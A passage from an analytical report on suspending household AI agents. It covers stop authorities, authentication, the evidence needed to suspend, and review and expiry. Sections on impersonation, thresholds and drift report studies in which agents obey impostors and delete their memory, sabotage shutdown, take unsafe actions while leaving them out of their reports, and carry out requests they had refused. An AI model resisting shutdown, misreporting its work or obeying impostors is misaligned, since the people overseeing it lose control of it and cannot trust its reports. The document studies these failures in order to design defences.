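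Suspending access stops new orders, but orders already waiting on the venue's books can still go through. The venue must therefore also have a "kill functionality" that cancels them. The rules provide for its use when a member asks for it because a technical fault prevents the member from deleting its own orders, when the order book contains erroneous duplicates, or when the venue or regulator has initiated a suspension. As the rules are worded, a clearing member can ask for a suspension but not for a cancellation. The rules provide for cancelling completed trades only when the venue's own systems have malfunctioned.

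The venue can use these powers quickly because its monitoring must produce an alert within five seconds of an event. It must publish its policies on suspension and cancellation, including how it resolves disputes, so a member can find out in advance who could stop its trading and how to object. The venue must also keep full records of those policies for at least five years.

A similar rule for households would let the bank hold payments from its own accounts on published terms, and let the payee report a suspicious payment but not suspend anything. The comparison is limited because members of an exchange are professional firms with staff on duty who can respond when the venue cuts them off, while a household principal may be asleep.

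Firms' own interests may also make them too slow or too quick to suspend an agent. Perez notes that whoever profits from an agent's continued operation may have little incentive to interrupt it, which would apply to a platform that charges for each task. But a shop that is losing a refund dispute would benefit if the customer's agent were suspended. A counterparty's power should therefore probably extend only to its own dealings with the agent. The shop can refuse an order or report what it has seen, but someone else should decide whether to suspend the agent.

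### Trained responders

California's vehicle code, as Counsel Stack reproduces it, requires manufacturers of driverless cars to give police officers and firefighters access to an override system that can immobilise a car or make it move. The manufacturer must also train them to use it and regularly review the training. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) explains that the state's 2026 regulations also require each manufacturer to have a plan with instructions for responders on dealing with its vehicles, including how to remove one from the road.

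In agent terms, this permission combines suspension and override. Firefighters need both because a driverless car that has stopped in front of a fire station still has to be moved. Training users and keeping the group small reduce but don't eliminate the risk that an intruder will move the car too.

Responders can also go through the company. A bill that CalMatters summarises requires each car to have a two-way voice link to a remote human operator. The company must answer a responder's call within 30 seconds, according to the California Department of Motor Vehicles' 2026 announcement, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. Digital Policy Alert's *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements* lists July 1, 2026 as the date the emergency provisions took effect.

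For a wider emergency, an official can send the manufacturer a geofencing message, an electronic instruction that marks out an area on the map. The manufacturer then has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid that area. According to a California State Assembly analysis of an earlier version of the bill, the manufacturer would give officials, on request, the information they needed to send such messages, and the official would report back once the situation had cleared.

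The message goes to the manufacturer, so the cars don't have to check whether the sender is a fire captain. Household agents could work the same way, with police or paramedics calling a staffed line at the platform. This would be slower than a bank's automatic check, and it would not help a sleeping principal whose partner never calls the police. Training officers would also be harder, because they can see the make of a stranded car but not which company runs the agent in a locked house. These powers are for officers dealing with one incident, and a government order to halt an AI system entirely needs a different legal basis.

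### Is this the person, and may they order this?

A system that receives a stop order has to check whether the sender is who they claim to be (authentication) and whether that person may order this particular stop (authorisation). If the sister who has standing over large payments proves her identity but asks the platform to cut off the principal's messages, the order fails authorisation because her standing doesn't cover messages. A stranger who writes "This is the partner, stop the payments" fails authentication, because they claim an identity that carries the right to stop payments but haven't proved it.

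*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes what can happen when an agent makes both judgements itself. The team gave six agents email accounts, file storage and the ability to run commands, and connected them to Discord, a group chat service. Over two weeks, twenty AI researchers used the agents and tried to break them. The paper presents eleven case studies of what went wrong and several attacks that failed.

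The stranger who copied an owner's display name was one of these researchers. The researcher had been asking an agent called Ash for information about other users, and Ash refused, saying that such requests should go to its owner, Chris. The researcher then changed their display name to "Chris" in the same channel. Ash checked the account's user ID, which doesn't change with the display name, and refused again.

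Next, the researcher opened a new private channel under the same false name. Ash had no access there to the earlier conversation, in which it had checked the ID. This time it did not check, and it accepted the researcher as Chris. It complied with an order to shut down, deleted the files that held its memory, tool settings and records of past interactions, and gave the researcher administrative access.

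Other researchers stopped or redirected agents without pretending to be anyone:

- One complained that Ash had published their name without consent, which was true, and rejected every remedy it offered. Ash eventually agreed to leave the server and stopped answering people who had nothing to do with the dispute. The owner reversed this with one message.
- Another persuaded Ash to adopt a "constitution" in an online document that the researcher could edit. The researcher later added a list of banned members, and Ash removed them from the server. A "holiday" in the same document led Ash to try to make other agents shut down.

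In the first of these cases, someone with no right to suspend another person's agent effectively did so by making it apologise. In the second, the agent itself issued stop orders on the authority of a text file.

The study shows that such failures can happen, but Shapira and colleagues did not try to estimate how often. Several researchers tried to impersonate the owner and failed before one found the private-channel method. Agents also rejected more than 14 variations of messages with fake administrator tags. The software was at an early stage, and the agents had unusually broad permissions. Even so, a stop control that blocks most impostors isn't good enough if the others can get through by trying again in a new channel.

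Agents have a similar weakness with the labels on other AI systems. In *Trust the Brand, Lose Control*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) built 1,890 tasks in which a coordinating agent consults helper agents, one of which has a risky goal. Swapping the labels showing each helper's model family made the coordinator obtain the risky response nearly three times as often. When another helper contradicted the risky response, the coordinator still acted on the risky one in 72% of cases on average. Hiding the labels was the most consistent defence. The figures don't carry over to stop orders, because the labels were on helpers rather than on people giving such orders, but in both studies an agent granted power based on a name that anyone could have changed.

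An agent can also make the opposite mistake and refuse a stop from someone entitled to order it. Perez cites experiments by Schlatter and colleagues with thirteen models and over 100,000 trials, in which some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs to finish a task. They did so even when explicitly told to allow the shutdown. Moving that instruction into the system prompt, the standing instructions that outrank anything a user types, made most models more likely to resist. These, too, were artificial tests. But even an agent with no tendency to resist could refuse a stop if the false invoice had misled it, just as it would confirm the payments if the bank asked.

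### Checking the order outside the agent

Both checks therefore belong in the control program outside the agent that carries out the stop. For the household, it could work as follows:

1. The sister opens the platform's app and asks it to hold payments. The request goes to the control program and never passes through the agent's inbox or chat.
2. Her phone signs the request with a digital key stored on it. The signed text names the agent, the function to stop and the time, so that somebody who copies the message can't use it again next week or against another agent.
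3. The program verifies the signature, which is the authentication step.
4. It then looks up her entry in a list the principal has set, and finds that she may hold payments but nothing else. This is the authorisation step.
5. The program blocks the payments, records who ordered the hold, and tells the sister that it has worked.

The agent takes no part in this process and learns of the suspension only when its payment requests stop going through. The list of people authorised to order a suspension must also be kept where the agent can't edit it. In *Agents of Chaos*, the agents could change their own operating instructions, so anyone able to persuade an agent to rewrite them could have changed a list kept there.

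Shapira and colleagues suggest partly fixing the impersonation they found by writing the owner's permanent user ID into the agent's instructions. That would help on Discord, but it would be harder to apply across email, text messages and other services that may have no comparable ID. It would also still depend on the model to compare the sender's ID with the owner's every time.

Someone who fails the checks may still be right about the emergency. If a neighbour reports smoke, the program shouldn't stop the agent on the neighbour's word alone, but it shouldn't discard the report either. It can pass the report to the platform's duty staff or to a named contact, much as a passenger alarm alerts the driver.

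The platform should decide how much proof of authority to require based on what the order would do. An emergency stop on an oven needs none. An unlocked phone may be enough for a one-hour hold on payments, since a mistaken hold does little harm and strict checks could keep out the owner's sister if she has forgotten her password. Sending money elsewhere or restarting the agent should require more. Requiring the same proof for every order would either lock out helpers in an emergency or let someone with a stolen phone redirect rent payments.

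Even a valid signature shows only that somebody used the sister's key, not that she was holding the phone or acting free of pressure. Unlike an escalator's stop button, a system that records who ordered each stop at least lets people ask about it afterwards. But the record may name the wrong person when people live together and know each other's passcodes.

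## What evidence justifies a suspension, and how much to stop

How much evidence justifies a suspension depends on how much harm would come from stopping the agent wrongly and how much from waiting too long. Three odd payments in the middle of the night don't prove that anything is wrong with the household's agent, but the rest of the money may be lost if the holder waits for proof. Stopping the agent at every oddity, though, would often disrupt legitimate work.

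### The basic rule

Let p be the probability, on the evidence the holder has, that the agent is causing harm. H is the harm that a stop would prevent in that case, and C is the cost of a needless stop. A stop saves H with probability p and wastes C with probability 1 − p, so it is worthwhile when

pH > (1 − p)C

Adding pC to both sides and dividing by C + H gives the threshold:

p > C / (C + H)

Suppose the household's account still holds $20,000, all of which would go to the false invoice before anyone woke up, and a needless stop would cost $500 in late fees and wasted time. The threshold is then 500 / 20,500, or about 2.4%. H includes only what a stop can still save, so the three payments already made don't count. If the stop has only an even chance of working, H falls to $10,000 and the threshold rises to about 4.8%.

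With a threshold this low, most stops will turn out to be needless. At exactly 2.4%, there are about forty needless stops for each one that prevents a theft. A needless stop is different from a false suspension, which is a stop the holder orders without adequate grounds. A bank that acts on a 5% chance of fraud has adequate grounds even if the payments turn out to be a genuine deposit. Someone who stops the agent out of spite has ordered a false suspension, even if the stop happens to interrupt a fraud.

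A person woken at 3:15 a.m. can't tell a 2% chance from a 5% one. The rule is more useful to a bank or platform that sets its suspension triggers in advance, when it can look at past cases, than to someone deciding on the spot.

### Waiting for better evidence

The basic rule assumes that the holder must decide now. Suppose instead that the bank can reach the partner within ten minutes, at a cost of $20 in staff time, and that the partner will know whether there is a flat. The fourth payment goes out in the meantime, so waiting loses $4,000 if the invoice is false. The expected costs are:

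- doing nothing: 20,000p
- stopping at once: 500(1 − p)
- asking first: 20 + 4,000p

Asking first costs the least when p is between about 0.1% and 10.7%. Because the bank may get a quick, reliable answer, the threshold for an immediate stop rises from 2.4% to 10.7%, and even suspicions too weak to justify a stop become worth checking. If the partner answers only 60% of the time, and the bank stops the payments when nobody answers, that threshold drops to 6.5%. The bank could do better still by holding only the fourth payment while it asks, since the ten minutes would then cost almost nothing.

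*When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) addresses a general version of this choice, in which an agent decides whether to act on something in its memory. The procedure compares the expected loss from acting with the loss from abstaining, and seeks more information only if it is worth obtaining. It also separately limits the probability of a severe loss, so an action that is harmless on average can still be ruled out if it carries a small chance of disaster. This limit makes sense for a household, where some possible harms are hard to measure in dollars.

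### Irreversible harm, and people who depend on the agent

If the bank could recover 90% of any stolen money the next day, a stop would save only $2,000 of the $20,000, and the threshold would rise to 20%. Irreversible harm therefore justifies a stop on much weaker evidence than harm that can be repaired. But a needless stop can also do irreversible harm. If the landlord lets the flat to somebody else because the deposit is late, and the principal would have paid $5,000 to avoid that, the threshold is again 20%, even with the full $20,000 at stake.

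Stopping everything is harder to justify when the agent also runs the heating and the locks. Suppose a full stop on a January night would do the principal's elderly father an expected $5,000 worth of harm. He would be just as cold whether the invoice is false or genuine, so this harm, D, doesn't shrink as the evidence of fraud gets stronger. The condition becomes pH > (1 − p)C + D, and the threshold for p is 5,500 / 20,500, or about 27%.

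Reduced mode, which here stops only the payments, avoids most of this loss. The table gives the expected loss from each choice at two levels of suspicion.

| Choice | 10% chance of fraud | 30% chance of fraud |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leave the agent running | $2,000 | $6,000 |
| Stop payments only | $450 | $350 |
| Stop everything | $5,450 | $5,350 |

At 30%, a holder who can only stop the whole agent would be right to do so, but stopping just the payments would cost about a fifteenth as much. A full stop is better than reduced mode only if it prevents enough additional harm to outweigh D. If a malfunctioning agent might also unlock the front door for a burglar, at a cost of $30,000, the chance of that would have to exceed one in six to justify a full stop.

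*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers build in a range of responses, from throttling and pausing an agent to isolating and terminating it. Organisations that deploy agents would then set thresholds in proportion to the problem's severity. For the household, throttling might mean letting the agent spend up to $200 an hour until the principal wakes, which would cover groceries but not the invoice.

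### What can set off a stop

The simplest trigger for a suspension is a danger that people can see. Nobody needs to estimate the probability of harm when an escalator is tightening a man's shirt around his throat. People can also see an oven overheating, but few of a household agent's mistakes are that obvious. A fraudulent payment, for example, looks like any other payment.

A fixed limit, such as $5,000 of payments to new accounts in one night, needs no interpretation, and the principal can set it in advance. It has to cover the total, because the agent in the example kept each payment under $5,000 by paying in instalments. It should also take effect automatically, because people who are supposed to stop often carry on. Perez cites an aviation study of unstable approaches, in which a plane comes in to land too fast or too high, for instance. Pilots are supposed to break off the landing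 and go around, but they do so in only about 3% of cases. Some laws also have the weakness of leaving the judgement to someone who would rather carry on. Perez notes that under the EU's AI Act, an organisation that uses a high-risk system must suspend it if there is reason to think it presents a risk, but the organisation largely decides for itself whether there is.

Limits on activity are cruder than limits on money. In *Agent Meltdowns*, Jha, Triedman and colleagues (2026) gave agents simple tasks and simulated ordinary errors, such as a missing file or a web page that would not load. In 64.9% of 2,000 runs, the agent did something unsafe to get around the error, such as searching unrelated private files or emailing strangers. The unsafe runs took more steps on average than the safe ones, so a cap on steps would stop some of them. But errors also lengthen harmless runs, and in a preliminary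 analysis the cap greatly reduced the agents' usefulness.

Automated alerts can pick up subtler signs, but their value depends on how often they are false. Suppose the household's agent goes wrong on one night in a thousand. With H at $20,000 and C at $500, a detector that catches every bad night immediately would still do more harm than good if it also stopped the agent on more than 4% of good nights. *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar calculation for simulated robot arms, where stopping a failing attempt saves time and a false alarm wastes an attempt that would have succeeded. An ideal detector would break even with false alarms on only 2.0–3.3% of successful attempts. One real monitor, tuned to a rate of 5%, did worse than never intervening.

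A system that predicts failure well can still make matters worse if it responds clumsily. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to predict when an agent would fail. Given a failing run and a successful one, it rated the failing one as riskier about 94% of the time. When it predicted failure, the system either undid the agent's last action or sent the agent a warning. These interventions cut one agent's success rate on a set of research questions by at least 25 percentage points, from the 64% it had achieved without them.

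Vasudev and colleagues derive a condition for when to intervene, p > d / (r + d), which has the same form as the basic rule. Here p is the share of runs that would fail without intervention, r is the share of those that the intervention rescues, and d is the share of otherwise successful runs that it ruins. In a pilot on simulated household chores, r was about 12% and d about 56%, so intervening would help only if more than 82% of runs were failing. About 89% were failing, and in the full test the success rate rose by 2.8 percentage points. These interventions are closer to overrides than to suspensions, because the agent kept running with its last action reversed or with new advice. A pause that keeps the agent's work intact should ruin fewer good runs.

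An accurate alert can also lead to the wrong conclusion. While Jha and colleagues were setting up their study, an agent failed to find a text file on a researcher's website and began collecting every text file it could find in the researcher's public code. One of them was a well-known AI safety test containing requests for help making a bioweapon. The team's OpenAI account was blocked, and the university's administration and campus security became involved.

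One person's report may be stronger evidence than any of these, because that person may know about the flat. How much it should raise p depends on how likely the person would be to make the same report if nothing were wrong. Suppose the chance of fraud is 1% before anyone calls. The partner would call on 60% of nights with a fraud and on 1% of nights without one, so a call from the partner raises p to about 38%. The sister, who dislikes the idea of the flat, would call on 60% of nights with a fraud but also on 30% of nights without one, so her call raises p only to 2%, which is still below the threshold. A report from someone who stands to gain from the stop should likewise count for less.

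An agent's own account is poor evidence that it is behaving safely. In the runs Jha and colleagues studied, the agent's final report to the user left out about half of the more serious unsafe behaviour. A refusal in the agent's log is not conclusive either. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) describes agents that correctly refused a malicious request in words but later began carrying it out, because nothing in the program made the refusal final.

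### Gradual drift

Some harm builds up through steps that each look reasonable. Suppose an insurer emails a question about the father's claim. The agent opens his medical letters to find the answer, copies the relevant pages into a summary, and sends it to everyone on the email, including a contractor who should not have seen it. Reading letters, writing summaries and answering emails are all part of the agent's job. Perez argues that this kind of drift gives regulators no trigger to act on, because it appears only when somebody looks at the steps together.

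The threshold rule can fail in the same way if the holder applies it to one step at a time. If the threshold is 2.4% and each step carries a 0.5% chance of serious harm, every step falls below it. But after five steps, the chance that at least one was harmful is 1 − 0.995⁵, or about 2.5%, which is above the threshold. A monitor for drift therefore has to track the combined risk of all the steps so far.

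*SafetyDrift* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) describes such a monitor. It tracks three things: the most sensitive data the agent has seen, the most powerful tool it has used, and whether its actions can be undone. Fixed rules turn these into one of five risk levels, from "safe" to "violated". The monitor uses past runs to estimate how often agents move between levels in a single step, then calculates the chance of a violation within the next few steps. If the chance is too high, it can block the next action or ask a person to approve it. For the father's letters, that would mean holding one email and letting the agent continue its other work.

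One study tested a monitor on an agent based on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, which performed 40 office tasks in a simulated environment. Of the 357 runs, 72 were kept for testing. The monitor caught 36 of the 38 test runs that ended in a violation (94.7%), on average 3.7 steps before the violation, and flagged 4 of the 34 clean runs (11.8%). A language model that judged each step separately caught 52.6% of the violations and flagged 38.2% of the clean runs. Showing it the three most recent actions raised these figures to 57.9% and 47.1%.

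The result is less impressive than it looks, because the type of task predicted almost all of the outcomes. All 100 runs on research and communication tasks ended in a violation, as did 80 of the 100 on data handling, but only 6 of the 157 on system administration and debugging did. A rule that flagged every communication and data task, without watching the agent, would have done at least as well as the monitor, catching 180 of the 186 violations (96.8%) and flagging 20 of the 171 clean runs (11.7%). The study mainly shows that the jobs that need watching are those in which an agent handles sensitive material and can also send it somewhere.

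The violations are uncertain too. The software that labelled the runs recorded when an agent had sent an email after reading sensitive data, but could not check what the email said. Dhodapkar and Pishori acknowledge that some agents may have removed the private details first, in which case the recorded violation was harmless.

Even if these rates are taken at face value, an alert alone would not justify stopping the household's payments. If the agent goes wrong on one night in a thousand, an alert raises p to only about 0.8%. For p to reach the 2.4% threshold, the agent would have to go wrong on about one night in 320. When p is below the threshold, the alert is a reason to ask the partner.

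### What the incident record shows

The AI Incident Database is a public catalogue of reported harms and near-harms involving AI. Perez used it to study who stopped the AI systems in these incidents and what was missing when nobody did. In about 80% of cases, nobody stopped the system. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, coded the incidents using the same written instructions. Perez set aside 187 of the 1,400 incidents because AI was incidental to the harm. The study did not count it as a stop when a company withdrew its product after the harm was complete.

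Of the 241 stops, only 32 came from a technical cut-off inside the system. The rest came from companies withdrawing a product, infrastructure providers cutting it off, regulators and courts. In 340 of the 972 incidents without a stop, somebody could have used an existing one but did not. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle, but either nobody had the authority to require one or the technology did not exist. The balance between the two varied greatly with the type of harm.

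| Type of harm | Authority missing | Technology missing | Share missing authority |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Economic | 128 | 11 | 92% |
| Societal | 129 | 14 | 90% |
| Informational | 236 | 50 | 83% |
| Physical | 13 | 51 | 20% |

For agents, the problem was usually missing technology (30 cases) rather than missing authority (5 cases). But most of those 30 cases involved vehicles or robots, and only six involved software agents, so they are weak evidence about an agent that pays bills.

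The two models that coded the incidents agreed on whether to keep an incident in 91% of cases, on what stopped the system in 80%, and on whether a stop had been feasible in 60%. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and runs from 0 (no better than chance) to 1 (perfect), was 0.47, 0.46 and 0.32 respectively. Perez points out that kappa understates agreement when most cases fall into one category, as they do here. But when Perez rechecked 24 of the harder cases on which the models had agreed, five needed correcting.

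The finding that so few stops occurred is fairly robust. Where the coders disagreed and no other rule settled the matter, Perez assumed a stop had occurred, and the opposite assumption would raise the no-stop share to about 86%. The finding about missing authority is weaker because it depends on a coding rule. Under the instructions, both models had to treat deepfakes and similar AI-generated content as cases of missing authority, and Claude cited that rule in 331 of the 506 cases in that group. Someone who thinks the main obstacle is that such content can't be reliably screened would count many of those cases as technical.

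The database also can't supply the numbers that the threshold rule needs. It contains what people reported publicly, which favours visible harms such as deepfakes over a payment that a family quietly wrote off. It can't be used to estimate p, because it doesn't count the times an agent behaved oddly and nothing was wrong, or C, which depends on needless stops. Banks and platforms could collect both figures by recording how each of their alerts turned out, including the false alarms.

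## Notice, expiry, review and return to service

When a holder acts first, the principal must be told and both sides heard afterwards, and each step needs a deadline and someone responsible for it. Suppose the sister, as one of the principal's named contacts, receives an automatic alert about the payments and orders a hold on them at 3:15 a.m. The heating and locks keep running, and the principal is asleep.

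### The first hour

The sister should have to give a reason, but not before the hold takes effect, because the fourth payment may go out while she is writing. She also needs a deadline, or she may never write the reason, or may fit it to what she learns later. A reasonable compromise is to stop the payments at once and let the hold lapse after 30 minutes unless she has sent a short statement, which the platform then locks. The statement should cover what she saw and what would prove her wrong. For example, if she writes "Three payments of $4,000 to a new account; fine if it's the deposit on the flat", the principal can settle the matter by showing the reviewer one document.

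The platform should notify the principal immediately, through a channel that the agent can't read or answer. A phone call that rings even in silent mode would work, and if the principal picks up, the matter may be resolved within minutes. The notice should explain what has stopped and why, what is still running, when the hold ends and how to object.

If the suspension expires a fixed time after the principal receives the notice, a holder can prolong it by delaying the notice. If the time for objecting runs from the order, a principal who sleeps until seven loses almost four hours of it. A rule can avoid both problems by having the suspension expire a fixed time after the order and starting the time for objecting when the notice reaches the principal.

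Before anyone repairs or restarts the agent, the platform should copy its log, memory and pending tasks, and the invoice that set off the payments. The copy has to be stored where the agent can't write to it, because an agent can destroy evidence just by following orders, as Ash did when it deleted its memory files for an impostor. The copy should go to the reviewer, not the sister.

The law offers little guidance on any of this. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments, including laws and company frameworks, and found none that fully specified what to preserve after a stop or when operation may resume.

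### Break-the-glass access in hospitals

Hospitals have long had a power that people use first and justify later, called "break-the-glass" access. It lets a clinician open a patient's record when the normal rules would keep it closed, such as when a patient arrives unconscious. *A Portable, Patient-Possessed Health Record* gives the usual conditions: the clinician must state a justification, the system logs the access automatically, and a review follows.

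In practice the review may never happen. *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems* (Rostad and Edsberg, 2006) examined the logs of a hospital where staff used exceptions to the access rules so often and so widely that Rostad and Edsberg no longer considered them exceptions. Auditing the log for misuse was infeasible, partly because of its size and partly because many of the recorded reasons were stock phrases or uninformative.

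Most of this use was probably unrelated to emergencies. *Tilgangsstyring av elektronisk pasientjournal* (Hystad, 2014), a Norwegian master's thesis on access to patient records, reports Røstad's later figures for eight hospitals over one month. Staff used the emergency override 67 times and a milder exception, meant for legitimate needs that the normal rules had not foreseen, 54,096 times. The milder exception accounted for 17% of all record accesses.

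Emergency overrides usually require extra steps. Clinicians may have to write a reason, retype their password and repeat the process for each part of the record. These steps may have kept the override rare, but so may the availability of a milder exception that is easier to use. Hystad also cites a project at an Oslo hospital, where about a third of the most frequent users of the milder exception did not deliberately choose the reason they gave. An agent platform could easily repeat this mistake. If it offers the sister a one-tap "pause for now" next to the formal hold, she will probably tap that, and the statement, the notice and the time limit will not apply.

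Where staff did write informative reasons, Rostad and Edsberg found them useful for working out how to meet the same needs without an exception. If the sister's holds are all on first payments to new accounts, for instance, the principal could have the bank delay those payments automatically.

Reviewing every use is rarely possible. *Explanation-Based Auditing* (2011) reports that the University of Michigan Health System logged over 4 million record accesses in one week, and proposes having software look for an explanation for each so that people examine only the unexplained ones. Hystad describes an Oslo trial in which software scored about 7.3 million look-ups for unusual patterns. It gave 150 an especially high score, and managers followed up 29. That is a manageable number, but it doesn't measure how much snooping the software missed.

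A large agent platform would face the same problem. If it served ten million households and each had two holds a year (both figures are invented), it would have about 55,000 holds a day. Reviewing each one for ten minutes would take more than 1,100 full-time staff. Reviewing only the 5% that a principal contested or that software flagged would take about 57. However, a principal who is afraid of the holder may not contest a hold.

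Even a brief, prompt warning can change behaviour. Jiang, Culbertson and Bai (2022), in *Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees' Unauthorized Access*, followed 444 employees of a large US medical centre who had opened records without authorization. The centre emailed 219 of them about the violation the same night. Only 4 of these (2%) did it again within the seven-month trial, compared with 90 of the 225 (40%) who received no email. Those 90 committed 326 further violations, 313 of which involved the same patient's record as before.

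That pattern suggests that many of the employees were curious about one particular person, as is likely in a family too. It would be very easy to send the holder an immediate message, such as "You have held this agent's payments, and a reviewer will ask you why". But the message may be less effective on a controlling partner, who may not care what a platform thinks, than on hospital employees, who could lose their jobs. Culbertson works for a company that sells this kind of monitoring, so an independent repetition of the trial would be welcome.

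Close monitoring can deter proper use as well. In one survey that Hystad cites, 14.7% of respondents agreed at least slightly that thinking about the log had stopped them from reading something they should have read for their work. A sister who expects to be interrogated after every hold may let a suspicious payment through.

Suspending an agent differs from opening a patient's record in an important way, because it deprives the principal of the agent's help for as long as the suspension lasts. A patient whose record is opened may lose privacy but can still pay the rent. A review weeks later may be adequate for a hospital log, but it is far too late for a principal whose payments have stopped.

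### Why expiry alone fails

A rule that every suspension ends after a fixed time works even if nobody reviews the suspension. But on its own, it doesn't prevent whoever holds the power from ordering another suspension as soon as the first one ends.

Suppose each hold lasts for a time T, and the rule requires a gap of at least D before the next one. A holder who uses the power as often as possible produces a repeating cycle of length T + D, and the agent is stopped for T of it. The share of time that the holder can keep the agent stopped is therefore

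T / (T + D)

| Length of each hold (T) | Required gap (D) | Largest share of time stopped |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 24 hours | None | 100% |
| 24 hours | 24 hours | 50% |
| 24 hours | 6 days | 14% |
| 1 hour | None | 100% |
| 1 hour | 23 hours | 4% |

Without a gap, shortening the hold achieves nothing except making the holder press the button more often. A holder could even automate that.

The gap also has to apply to the agent, not to each contact separately. If three contacts each have their own six-day gap and take turns, they can keep the agent stopped for three days in seven, or 43% of the time, and seven contacts could keep it stopped permanently. But then, if the sister orders a hold on Monday because she is annoyed about the flat, the partner can't order another on Tuesday to stop a real fraud. The rule therefore needs to allow a second hold during the gap if someone on duty at the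 platform first agrees that there is new evidence.

The formula measures only the share of time an agent spends on hold, and a holder acting in bad faith can choose the timing. A one-hour hold is enough to do harm if it covers the last hour for paying a deposit. A 24-hour hold every seven days could fall on every weekly payday.

Expiry can also end a justified suspension too soon, while the false invoice is still in the inbox. A safer rule would let the agent prepare payments after the suspension expires but require the principal to approve each one.

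### Deciding whether the suspension continues

Many suspensions won't need a formal review. After reading the notice, the principal may agree with the sister or produce the tenancy agreement to show that the payment is legitimate. If only the principal's own money is at risk, their informed answer should normally settle the matter, provided that it doesn't come through the agent. A principal who has been deceived by a fake invoice may also insist that it is genuine, so the platform should first explain what looks wrong, such as a payee whose name differs from the landlord's. If the agent endangers other people, for example by emailing the father's medical letters to strangers, the principal's wish to restart it is not enough.

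The platform can decide the remaining cases quickly and has the logs, but it has interests of its own, such as avoiding liability if it restarts the agent. An outside body, like the ombudsmen who handle complaints about banks, would be more independent but would probably take days. A court can compel people to give evidence but is slower still. The most practical arrangement may be for a platform employee who had no part in the suspension to decide within hours, with a right of appeal to an outside body.

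The reviewer has to decide separately whether the sister had adequate grounds at 3:15 and whether the hold should continue now. The first question depends on what she could know at the time, so the reviewer may find that she was right to order the hold and still end it at once because the flat is real. Treating every hold that proves needless as misconduct would discourage people from acting.

Both sides need a chance to speak, but they can do so separately. The reviewer could send the principal the sister's statement, ask for a reply by noon, and then ask the sister about any facts the principal disputes. Separate exchanges are slower than a joint call, but they make it harder for one relative to intimidate the other.

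Whoever wants the suspension to continue should have to justify it, because the sister chose to intervene and a principal can hardly prove that an agent will never do anything wrong. Either side may lack the evidence it needs because the platform holds the logs, so the reviewer should collect them rather than rely on what each side can supply.

Continuing a hold should also require stronger evidence over time, because a needless hold costs more the longer it lasts. In the earlier example, a hold that costs $500 if needless and could save $20,000 is worthwhile if the chance of fraud is at least 2.4%. If each further day costs another $500, a ten-day hold costs $5,000, and the threshold rises to 5,000 / 25,000, or 20%. A suspicion that justified stopping the payments overnight may therefore not justify stopping them for ten days.

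What the agent may do during the review is a separate decision. Keeping it stopped protects the money but gives the holder what they wanted until the review ends. Restarting it whenever the principal objects makes the suspension almost useless against a principal who is harming others. Having the principal approve each payment avoids much of this difficulty if they are available. If they are in hospital and can't do so, the reviewer may have to let regular bills through and hold all other payments.

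The rule must also cover what happens if the reviewer does not act. An overworked platform can turn a one-night hold into an indefinite one if the agent stays stopped until the review is done, but it can release a dangerous agent by neglect if the agent restarts automatically. When a private person has ordered a hold on the principal's own payments, the better default is probably to end the hold and require approval for each payment for a while. When the agent threatens other people, the suspension should continue and the case should pass automatically to another reviewer.

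### Gun orders and the prompt hearing

Extreme risk protection orders (ERPOs) are a close precedent for a suspension that a relative starts. These are US civil court orders that temporarily bar a person from having or buying guns. They were in effect in 22 states as of June 2026, according to *Police have more standing* (Kravitz-Wirtz, Dent and colleagues, 2026). A police officer, or in some states a relative or partner, petitions a judge. The judge usually decides on a short-term order without hearing from the person it would restrict, then holds a full hearing where that person can respond.

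*Extreme risk protection order use in six US states* (Barnard, Betz and colleagues, 2025) covers 6,634 petitions filed up to June 2020. About 94% began with a one-sided request for a temporary order. Judges granted 88.7% of these requests in the three states with complete records, and over 98% in Florida. The temporary orders lasted up to 7 days in Maryland, 21 in California and 14 in the other four states. At the full hearings, 77.5% of cases ended with a longer order, including those in which the person agreed to it. Judges denied 7.2%, and most of the rest were dismissed or had another or unknown outcome.

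*Extreme risk protection orders in King County, Washington* reports that judges there granted all 75 temporary orders requested in 2017 and 2018, all but two of them filed for by police. Such a high grant rate is hard to interpret. Petitioners may bring only strong cases, or judges may rarely refuse when only one side is present.

Colorado's figures are more informative because relatives filed many of the petitions. *Colorado's first year of extreme risk protection orders* (Barnard, McCarthy and colleagues, 2021) analysed 86 petitions from 2020. The table's totals for each type of petitioner are calculated from the percentages in that paper.

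| Who filed | Petitions | Temporary orders | Year-long orders |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Police | 52 | 50 | 44 |
| Family or household members | 34 | 11 | 5 |

Judges granted a temporary order on almost every police petition but on only a third of those from relatives. After a hearing, 88% of the temporary orders that police had obtained became year-long orders, compared with 5 of the relatives' 11. The numbers are small, but they suggest that the hearing matters most when a relative has started the case. The police may have had better evidence, such as earlier incident reports, or judges may have trusted them more. The researchers could not tell whether the petitions that judges dismissed for lack of evidence were unfounded or badly prepared.

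The pattern in later years was similar. *Petitions for Extreme Risk Protection Orders and Second Amendment Sanctuary Status* (Knoepke, Barnard and colleagues, 2024) covers 353 Colorado petitions from 2020 to 2022. Judges issued 238 temporary orders, and 71 of them (30%) did not lead to a year-long order. Some petitioners switched to a different kind of protection order, so not all 71 were mistakes. Still, without a second hearing, nobody would have re-examined these orders, which judges had issued after hearing from only one side.

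Opponents of Colorado's law had feared that people would misuse it. The study of the first year found obvious misuse in 4 of the 86 petitions (4.7%). Judges denied all four. In each case the petitioner had falsely described their relationship to the other person. One petitioner faced a perjury charge. The others were a prisoner who filed against guards, someone who filed against a neighbour after apparently misunderstanding the law, and a person who claimed to live with an entire police department.

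That is encouraging, but the study defined misuse narrowly. It counted falsely claimed relationships and treated a perjury charge as the sign of malice. A husband who exaggerated his wife's threats to gain an advantage in a divorce would appear in the figures as an ordinary petitioner, whether he won or lost. The study shows that courts caught crude abuses, but it provides little evidence about subtle ones.

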